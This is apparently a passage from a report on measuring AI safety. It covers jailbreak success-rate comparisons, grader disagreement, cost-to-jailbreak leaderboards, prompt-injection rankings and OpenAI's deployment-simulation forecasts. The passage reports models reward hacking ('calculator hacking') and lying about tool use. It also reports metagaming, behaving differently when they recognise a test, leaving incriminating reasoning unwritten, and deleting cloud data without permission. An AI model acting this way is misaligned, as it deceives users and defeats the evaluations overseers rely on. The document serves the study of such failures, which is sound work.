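Results from different tests can still be compared if the difference between the tests could only have favored the model that did worse. Suppose attackers break model A on 2% of requests within 100 attempts and model B on 10% with a single attempt, using the same requests, attacks and grader. Model A's single-attempt rate can't be higher than 2%, so A is more robust against a single attempt. If A's rate were 10% after 100 attempts and B's were 2% after one, the results wouldn't show which model was more robust.

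### The choice of grader

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took one from earlier research or left the definition to the grading model.

Wan and colleagues tested how much this matters by running eight graders from these papers on identical replies. The replies came from two small open models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, under two kinds of attack using the 520 AdvBench requests. For one attack, the first author also labelled all 1,040 replies by hand. The table compares those labels with the results from the two graders that disagreed most about the models.

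| Who decided | Success rate against Llama-2 | Success rate against Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

A paper using the HarmBench classifier could have concluded that Llama-3 was more robust, and one using OpenAI Moderation could have concluded the opposite. The human labels show no clear difference.

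The two graders made different errors. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama-3, mostly requests for fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation evaluates the reply without the request, and it flagged many refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons. Of the 40 Llama-3 replies it flagged, the annotator judged only six to be successful attacks.

Overall agreement among graders can hide such problems. All eight graders gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 replies, or 89%, but 918 of these were failed attacks. The graders disagreed on the other 112 replies, which included 39 of the 48 that the annotator counted as successful attacks.

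Changing the cutoff on a single grader also had a large effect. For one grader that scored harm from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% when only 5s did.

Part of the disagreement is about what harm means. One model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. This could count as a success because the model did what the user asked, or as a failure because nobody would believe the story. Wan and colleagues required a plausible harmful consequence for fake news, but for weapons or hacking they counted a reply with steps to follow even if the steps would not work. A different annotator could reasonably have chosen otherwise, and Wan and colleagues treat their labels as one reference point instead of the truth.

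The reversal is modest. Under six of the eight graders, the two models were within one percentage point of each other, and the HarmBench classifier's gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Under all eight, the second attack worked far better than the first, by between 58 and 91 points. A gap that large would probably hold under a different grader, but a gap of a few points may not. Wan and colleagues recommend checking the grader against a small set of human labels and reporting results from more than one grader.

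### The cost of finding a reusable attack

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to break them. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in July on harmful requests in five domains, from biological weapons to cyberattacks. They ran 1,000 attacks assembled at random from a collection of mostly public techniques, and 500 assembled by experts from the same collection. They call an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

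| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

All four models were tested with the same attacks, requests and success rule, so comparing them is much sounder than comparing results from different companies' system cards. The cost of breaking a model is also easier to interpret than a success rate with an unstated budget. The cost for Grok 4.5 supports the claim that someone with FAR.AI's tools and no particular skill could break it cheaply.

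The cost of finding a universal jailbreak depends on more than how often attacks succeed. Random search found 3.5 times as many in Grok as in Gemini, but finding one in Gemini cost 4.8 times as much. The rest of the difference must come from other parts of the calculation, such as the price of each attempt or the correction for near-duplicate attacks. Timm and colleagues found that other ways of estimating the cost changed the dollar figures but not the ranking.

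The 75% threshold also means that a model with a hundred attacks that each worked on 74% of requests would have no universal jailbreaks, while a model with a single attack that worked on 76% would have one. A single figure per model can also hide opposite changes in different domains. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in every other domain.

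The search found no universal jailbreak for Claude or GPT in 1,000 random attacks. By the rule of three, this suggests that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks are universal. But the techniques can be combined into more than 100 million different attacks, so if the 1,000 were a fair sample, as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks could still exist. The $14,000 cost is a lower bound for the same reason, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

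The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which FAR.AI plans to cover in later versions. Others have had more success against GPT-5.6 Sol. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, and says an alleged narrow jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 led the US government to shut down access to that model days after its launch. Neither case contradicts FAR.AI's result, because a narrow attack would not count as universal and a different search can find different attacks.

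An attacker's skill matters a great deal when a model is already weak. Against Grok, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The $58 figure therefore applies to an attacker who doesn't learn from earlier attempts, and FAR.AI calls its cost figures optimistic. Experts mostly found the same weak spots as random search, though. For the two vulnerable models, the per-domain success rates of random and expert-guided attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. A cheap random search may therefore be good at finding where a vulnerable model is weakest but bad at estimating how often a skilled attacker would succeed.

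The estimate may also be too high or too low for real attackers. Someone who copies a working attack from the internet doesn't have to search for one, though developers tend to block attacks that circulate widely. Someone who does search may alert the company's security staff with hundreds of failed attempts, and the estimate doesn't include the risk of being caught. It also covers only getting answers from the model, and carrying out an attack with a weapon takes much more than that.

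### Compromise within 15 attacks

In December, Gray Swan (2026) launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public ranking that covers 17 benchmarks with different units. For prompt injection, Gray Swan measures how often attackers compromise a model within 15 attacks. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, these are 15 different attacks rather than 15 tries with the same one. iAfrica reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result, at 2.3%, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL the worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

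For chemical and biological misuse, the tracker instead gives the chance of a break within one attempt, which can include several messages. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% on chemical misuse and 2.9% on biological misuse. Astra's 1.4% is not directly comparable with Argon's 2.3%. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance per attempt would become 19% over 15 attempts. The benchmarks also test different things, so comparing either figure with Argon's would not show which model is safer. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, so a single-attempt score shows only part of the risk.

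The unit can greatly affect even a single model's score. Nemotron was also the easiest model to break in Gray Swan's public contest in November, but only 11.4% of attempts succeeded there, with each user message counted as an attempt. With 15 independent attempts at that rate, an attacker would succeed 84% of the time, so the difference in counting could explain most of the gap between 11.4% and 94.3%. The contest and the benchmark also used different attacks.

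Judging by the contest figures, the attacker seems to matter as much as the number of messages. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% broke a model. About three quarters of participants never succeeded, while the other 1,179 averaged 133 breaks each, so the 2.8% average does not seem to describe either group well.

A score within 15 attacks can be used to compare how well models resist a shared set of attacks when the number of attempts is small and fixed. It doesn't estimate how often users will encounter a compromised agent, or the most an attacker with more time could achieve. The success rate of attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 nearly doubled between 10 and 100 attempts, and 100 is a modest number for a determined attacker.

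The source of the attacks could affect the ranking too. Gray Swan collects attacks through contests, and CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, analysed data from one of them. It found that attacks that worked on more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way around. A benchmark built mainly from attacks on less robust models could therefore make more robust models look safer than they are. CAISI values contests partly because models have become better at resisting known, fixed attacks, which makes fixed benchmarks less useful.

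Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. It does private evaluations for AI developers and created 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps full control over what it publishes. Nvidia ranked last on prompt injection, which does not suggest favouritism. Gray Swan keeps the test cases private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes them harder for outsiders to check.

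### The distance from ordinary traffic

Attack benchmarks are unlike what most people type into a chatbot. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with real queries, measuring similarity both by the words in each prompt and by a neural network's numerical summary of its meaning. On both measures, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of almost 0.2 to each other but less than 0.06 to real queries.

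These averages may exaggerate the separation. Ordinary queries range from recipes to tax returns, so two chosen at random may also have little in common. Even in a fair sample of the harmful requests in ordinary traffic, the requests would probably be more similar to each other than to everything else. Kaur also used two measures of the distance between whole collections, which avoid this problem. By these measures, the benchmarks are still separate from the real queries, but they are about as far from each other as from those queries. So a model's score on one of these benchmarks may not predict its score on the other, let alone its failure rate in ordinary use.

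As Kaur cautions, none of this measures how much the benchmarks differ from the real attacks they are meant to imitate. Measuring that would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur thinks building one should take priority over enlarging existing benchmarks.

Red-teamers have a stronger reply. Attackers don't draw their requests from average traffic. Timm and colleagues write that attackers look for the weakest link. In the notation used earlier, an ordinary user's risk of a failure is the average of *p*(*x*) weighted by *D*(*x*). An attacker looks for an input with a high *p*(*x*) and reuses it, so it hardly matters how rarely anyone else would type it. If one company's model refuses, an attacker can also try another company's, so the most vulnerable model available may matter more than the average one.

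This is a good reason not to judge a safeguard against weapons by its failure rate in average traffic, but it doesn't show that existing benchmarks reflect attackers' behavior well. Benchmarks use fixed lists of requests, while attackers change their approach when something fails, and only some are patient enough to make a hundred attempts.

To estimate how many attacks will succeed, an evaluator also needs to know how many attackers there are. Suppose one user in a million is an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success. Among 100 million users there would be 100 attackers, and about 63 of them would succeed. A random sample of 10,000 users would have a 99% chance of including no attackers. If one user in 1,000 were an attacker, about 63,000 attackers would succeed, but a red team would measure the same attack success rate.

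## Forecasting failures by replaying real conversations

A red team can't tell a developer how often ordinary users will run into a failure. The developer could count failures after release, but by then some users would already have encountered them. Deployment simulation estimates the rate before release by replaying old conversations with the unreleased model. The harassment estimates in OpenAI's system cards come from this method. Williams and colleagues published the main test of its accuracy in June 2026.

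### How a replay works

1. Researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest. The part they keep is called the prefix.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
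4. Researchers write a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, and stop editing it. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The last step is unusual for a safety test, because ordinary use can prove the forecast wrong.

Each replay covers only one reply, so the earlier replies in the conversation still come from the old model. Suppose a user asked the old model to plan a trip, hated the plan and swore at the model. The new model has to respond to the swearing, even though it might have written a better plan that didn't provoke any. In preliminary experiments, replaying several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

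### The study of the GPT-5 series

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before answering. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a web search.

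They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used OpenAI's challenge set, Production Benchmarks, which covers nine of the categories. The other was each behaviour's rate in the previous model.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts and hypotheses on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. This meant they couldn't adjust the new forecasts to fit the results, but OpenAI didn't have those forecasts when it released the model.

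### Predicting the direction of change

A developer may first want to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. The simulation predicted this well when the change was large. The table covers the nine categories in the challenge set across three launches.

| Size of the real change | Simulation correct | Challenge set correct |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
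| Less than 1.5 times | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All changes | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right about 84% of the large changes.

The simulation's lead over the challenge set rests on little evidence. Only four of the 13 large changes come from the blinded GPT-5.4 forecast. The five cases where the simulation was right and the challenge set was wrong all involve extremism or violent wrongdoing. In the three extremism cases, none of the models failed on the challenge set, so it predicted no change and the researchers counted it as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation is right in 9 of 10 and the challenge set in 7 of 10.

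The extremism cases show a weakness of challenge sets, which can't detect a change in a behaviour they never trigger. But the real rates were also tiny. GPT-5.2's rate of 0.8 per 100,000 replies is about two flagged replies in a sample of 200,000.

### Predicting the rate

Forecasting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies might have had a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some categories were more than 100 times as common as others, so a forecast that copied the previous model's rates would probably correlate strongly with the outcomes too.

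The registered tests asked whether the simulation beat the two simpler forecasts. If the grader flags *K* of *N* real replies and the forecast rate is *p*, the penalty for that category is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*.

A lower penalty means the forecast made the outcome less surprising. The researchers averaged the penalties across categories and calculated how often a result at least as favourable to the simulation would arise if neither method were better.

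| Version of the GPT-5.4 forecast | Against the previous model's rates | Against the challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | *p* = 0.64 | *p* = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing the outcomes | *p* = 0.20 | *p* = 0.006 |
| Final, with errors corrected after seeing the outcomes | *p* = 0.66 | *p* = 0.047 |

The study therefore does not support the hypothesis that the simulation beats assuming no change. The evidence that the simulation beats the challenge set is stronger but not conclusive. Williams and colleagues don't call the final result confirmatory, because they found and fixed a mistake in the challenge-set forecast after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts that existed at release did not significantly beat either alternative.

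The challenge set was also at a disadvantage in this comparison because its scores had to be converted into real-world rates. For each category, the researchers fitted a line relating scores to real rates, using data from only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the nonviolent wrongdoing cases, so the line predicted 0.7 incidents per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0.

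A few common behaviours largely determined the result of the comparison with the previous model's rates, because the same proportional error counts 100 times as much in a category that is 100 times as common. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
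| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but it predicted that fabricated facts would halve, and they became more common. The simulation had the worse average overall. Excluding fabricated facts would have reversed that result, while excluding lying about tools would have made the gap much wider. The fabricated facts category may also be unreliable, since OpenAI later suspected that removing identifying details from conversations was causing false positives.

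Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed a lot. Its forecast was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, this grouping, which can only be made after release, favours the simulation in the first group, because the previous model's rate is bound to be off by at least a factor of 1.5 there.

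A developer could instead look for large differences between the forecast and the previous model's real rate. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from that rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and five of them correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall. Comparing two simulated rates should work better, since biases common to both simulations partly cancel. OpenAI now makes this comparison in its system cards.

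### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a form of cheating in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, or earning credit in training without doing what the developers intended. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied.

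When the researchers later ran their audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1, the audit found calculator hacking. It would have revealed the problem before release, even though the old conversations contained no examples of it. This is good evidence that a replay can reveal something its designers weren't looking for. But it is one success with a relatively common behaviour, so it is little evidence that replays would reveal subtler or rarer ones.

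The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. With 700,000 conversations, the researchers could rule out any new kind that occurred in more than about one reply in 35,000. This limit assumes that the audit catches every behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new kinds.

Even after OpenAI knew about calculator hacking, the simulation greatly underestimated how common it would be. It forecast that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.4, but the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A developer who trusted the simulation would have thought the problem was nearly solved. Assuming no change would have underestimated the rate by a factor of only 3.2.

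### Where the errors come from

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the real product or because people start having different conversations. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations with users. This simulation has the same model and conversations as the real product, so apart from sampling noise, any difference from the real rate must come from the replay environment.

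Write *F* for the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, *S* for the rate when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations, and *A* for the actual rate. Then

*F*/*A* = (*F*/*S*) × (*S*/*A*).

*F*/*S* shows the effect of using older conversations, and *S*/*A* shows the effect of an unrealistic environment. The two effects can cancel out. If the older conversations double the estimate and the environment halves it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

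The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment alone must have lowered the estimate for calculator hacking at least eightfold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed this.

That is encouraging, because engineers can improve a replay more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But the misbehaviour rates being forecast also change with users' behaviour. In the median category, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than it did from one model to the next, although the largest shifts came between models. OpenAI also changed its system prompts (standing instructions to the model) during these periods, so users may not have caused all the variation.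 Williams and colleagues think the most recent conversations may be the best to replay.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

Agent sessions are harder to replay because the agent's next step depends on files, websites and programs that may have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would be dangerous because the model could leak data or delete files during the test.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model imitate the tools. When the agent runs a command, this tool simulator writes the result. Williams and colleagues tested it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, giving the simulator:

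- the original session, so that an identical command can get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, on which it can run commands
- a database of past commands and their results
- read-only access to online services

Another model judged realism by comparing a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and picking the one it thought was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% when the simulator had all four, close to the 50% that perfect imitation would give.

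A replay can fool the judge and still give the wrong failure rate, for example if the simulator rarely produces the unexpected errors that tempt an agent to cheat. The original session also helps less when the new model takes a different approach. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones, which is more direct evidence of accuracy than fooling a judge. In July, in the test for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card, a judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol chose the simulated sessions as the real ones only 42% of the time, so it could sometimes tell the difference.

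### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A dangerous model could look safe if it behaves better when it recognizes a test. Replayed conversations should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than invented ones do, because real people wrote the messages.

Williams and colleagues gave a complete transcript from GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked whether the transcript came from real use or a test. They also checked whether the model stated, in its reasoning before answering, that it was in a test of its alignment. Finally, they looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

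| Source of the transcripts | Detector says "test" | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The detector also classified 98.9% to 99.9% of transcripts from three other capability tests as tests. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

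These results show that the replay process adds no obvious signs of a test. But real and simulated traffic were bound to be fairly similar here, because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. In a forecast, a new model continues a conversation that an older model started, and it might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

A model can also recognise a test when asked without thinking about it while working. The detector recognised every SWE-bench transcript as a test, yet GPT-5.2's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test during those tasks.

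None of the three measurements shows how much GPT-5.2's behaviour would change if it believed the situation was real. The researchers also had a monitor rate how far metagaming affected the model's decisions, from 0 to 100. The average was 72.7 in the reward hacking tests and 0.05 in the simulation. But these ratings are judgements based on the model's written reasoning, which may be incomplete.

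Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested are better evidence. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research reported that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it had the opposite effect. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes training a model to act differently under test, then altering its internal activity to make it behave as if deployed. Both results show that awareness can affect behaviour, but neither measures its effect on OpenAI's forecasts.

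More awareness doesn't always mean better behaviour. In a study of its o3 model, OpenAI found metagaming alongside both good and bad actions. In one test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples between a late stage of training and release, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had become better behaved for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

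### Results since the study

OpenAI has continued to use deployment simulation, but its later system cards provide only limited checks of the method. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to replay its own real conversations with users and compared the resulting rates with the real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise. This check tests the replay environment but not whether the method can predict a new model's behaviour.

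The change of procedure that made the old harassment estimates unusable also prevented a proper check of the GPT-5.5 forecasts, which would have compared the published forecasts with what happened after the model's release. A developer that keeps improving its forecasting method may never test the version it used for its published forecasts.

The replay of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking. It predicted that, compared with GPT-5.5, the model would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content and misrepresent whether it had finished its work about 30% less often. OpenAI called these changes significant at the 10% level without correcting for the number of comparisons. At that level, up to one comparison in ten would look significant by chance even if nothing had changed.

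The same card reports a more encouraging result for coding agents. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, and monitoring of its use inside OpenAI found increases of a similar size. But some of the replayed sessions came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast wasn't based only on the old model's use.

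In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, which could explain some of the drop in flags. However, other tests also suggested that Astra was better behaved.

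### What a replay can miss

OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Researchers could include a larger share of risky conversations and correct for the oversampling afterwards, but this wouldn't reveal a failure that no old conversation can trigger.

Replaying old conversations can't show failures that come from new uses, such as when a new tool lets a model do new kinds of damage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how internal use of a model built for very long tasks revealed failures that existing pre-release evaluations had missed. Old conversations also can't capture how users react to a new model's replies. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses those reactions to find unknown failures after release.

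The replays also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, which don't appear in a user's ChatGPT history. People may prefer Temporary Chats for requests they want to keep private, so failure rates there could be quite different.

A forecast can match the measured failure rate even when both are wrong, because the same grader labels the simulated and the real replies. If the grader misses half of all lies in each set, both rates could be half the true rate. For misaligned behaviour, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning. It counts a false statement as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew it was false. A model that left such thoughts out of its reasoning would appear more honest.

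The published evidence on the method's accuracy comes from OpenAI, which built the models and alone has access to the conversations. OpenAI made the study more credible by registering its forecasts and publishing the failed hypothesis. The Decoder's news article *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% success rate for large changes but omitted the failure to beat the previous model's rates and the 21-fold error.

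### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders could run their own simulations if public conversations resembled private ones closely enough. WildChat is the obvious public dataset to use. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, from people who agreed to share their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replaying WildChat is therefore useful for rough estimates but much less useful for choosing between similar models.

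*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Forecasts this accurate would distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 100 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but not reliably from one that occurs once in 1,000. The replay also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate.

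Forecasts based on WildChat were much less accurate for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools, with errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat's conversations rarely involve tools and are mostly short. About two thirds of those sampled had at most two user messages.

Outside researchers usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer doesn't show whether the reasoning expressed doubt.

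Researchers can also use public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and their rankings on the two tests were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97.

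Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for this agreement. Ordinary chats may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults such as made-up facts. They also warn that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would be a better check.

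## Weighting and extrapolating from hard cases to ordinary use

A random sample of conversations contains few rare failures, while a set of hard cases contains many but doesn't show how common they are in ordinary use. An evaluator who knows how often each kind of case comes up in real use can address both problems with importance sampling, which means testing mostly on cases that are likely to fail and then weighting each result by how common that kind of case is.

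### Weighting the results of a harder test

Suppose the evaluator wants the failure rate for the target distribution *D*(*x*) but draws test cases from another distribution, *Q*(*x*). Each case gets the weight *w*(*x*) = *D*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), and the failure rate becomes

*R*(*D*) = Σ *D*(*x*) · *p*(*x*) = Σ *Q*(*x*) · *w*(*x*) · *p*(*x*).

In practice, the evaluator adds up the weights of the cases that failed and divides by the number of cases tested. The result is right on average if every case that is possible in use has some chance of entering the test. (Strictly, this is necessary only for cases that can fail.)

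Suppose 99% of traffic is ordinary and fails 0.01% of the time, while 1% is risky and fails 5% of the time. The true failure rate is about 0.06%. An evaluator who tests 5,000 cases of each kind will see a failure rate of about 2.5%, about 42 times the true rate, unless they weight the results for each kind by its share of traffic.

| Kind of case | Share of traffic | Share of test | Weight | Expected failures | Contribution to the estimate |
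|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0.5 | 0.01% |
| Risky | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 250 | 0.05% |

This example uses stratified sampling, which fixes the number of cases from each group in advance. The evaluator would need nearly three times as many randomly sampled conversations to get an equally precise estimate.

The saving is modest because one ordinary failure counts as much as 99 risky ones, and the test will probably contain at most one ordinary failure. If the grader wrongly flags a single ordinary case, the estimate rises by 0.02 percentage points, a third of the true rate. The estimate is most precise when about 82% of the test cases are ordinary. But if the evaluator knew that ordinary requests never failed, testing only risky ones would reduce the number of cases needed about a hundredfold. Weighting therefore saves the most test cases when the evaluator knows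 where nearly all the failures are.

### When the weights are wrong

The estimate depends heavily on the share of traffic that the evaluator believes is risky.

| Assumed share of risky requests | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.015% |
| 0.5% | 0.035% |
| 1% (correct) | 0.06% |
| 2% | 0.11% |
| 5% | 0.26% |

Testing more cases doesn't help, because the error is in the weights. But the evaluator can estimate the risky share with fairly little effort by sorting a random sample of conversations into the two groups, without running the new model on them. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, about 100 would be risky, which is enough to estimate the share to within about 20% of its true value.

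The risky test cases also have to resemble the risky requests in real traffic. If a red team writes cases that are harder than real requests and fail 20% of the time, even the correct weights will give an estimate of 0.21%, which is too high. An evaluator therefore can't estimate the failure rate in ordinary use just by multiplying a challenge set's failure rate by the share of difficult requests.

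Leaving out a kind of request altogether causes the opposite error. Suppose one request in 1,000 includes an image and half of those fail, but the test contains only text. The true failure rate would be about 0.11%, while the estimate would still be 0.06%.

### Self-driving cars in mixed traffic

Importance sampling has worked well in simulated tests of self-driving cars. Human drivers on US highways have an accident about once every 479,000 miles, so a test in ordinary traffic takes a very long time to show whether a car is safer. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, simulated traffic in which other cars usually drive naturally but occasionally do something dangerous. It works as follows:

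1. From recordings of drivers in Michigan, estimate how likely a driver is to make each of 33 manoeuvres in a given situation. The manoeuvres are a lane change to either side and 31 levels of acceleration or braking.
2. During the test, multiply the natural probability of each nearby car's possible manoeuvres by the estimated chance that the manoeuvre would lead to a crash with the car being tested.
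3. Find the car with the highest total. Choose its next manoeuvre sometimes from the natural probabilities and sometimes from a distribution that favours dangerous moves. All the other cars drive naturally.
4. Weight each crash by the probability of the manoeuvres in natural traffic divided by their probability in the test.

The researchers changed fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the tested car. Even so, one of their two simulated self-driving cars had an accident about every 5 miles, compared with every 1.54 million miles in natural traffic. After weighting, the accident rates in the two kinds of traffic agreed within the precision of the test.

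Estimating this car's accident rate to within about 30% took 23,200 drives of 400 metres each, compared with 141 million in natural traffic. Feng and colleagues put the saving at 35 million miles for this car and 10 million for the other. The exact saving is uncertain, since repeated tests of the first car with various settings needed only 2,270 to 9,400 drives on average, but it was large every time.

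In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose dangerous manoeuvres. In simulations, this reduced the number of drives needed by a factor of roughly 1,000 to 2,400. They also drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic to its inputs. They needed 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million on each.

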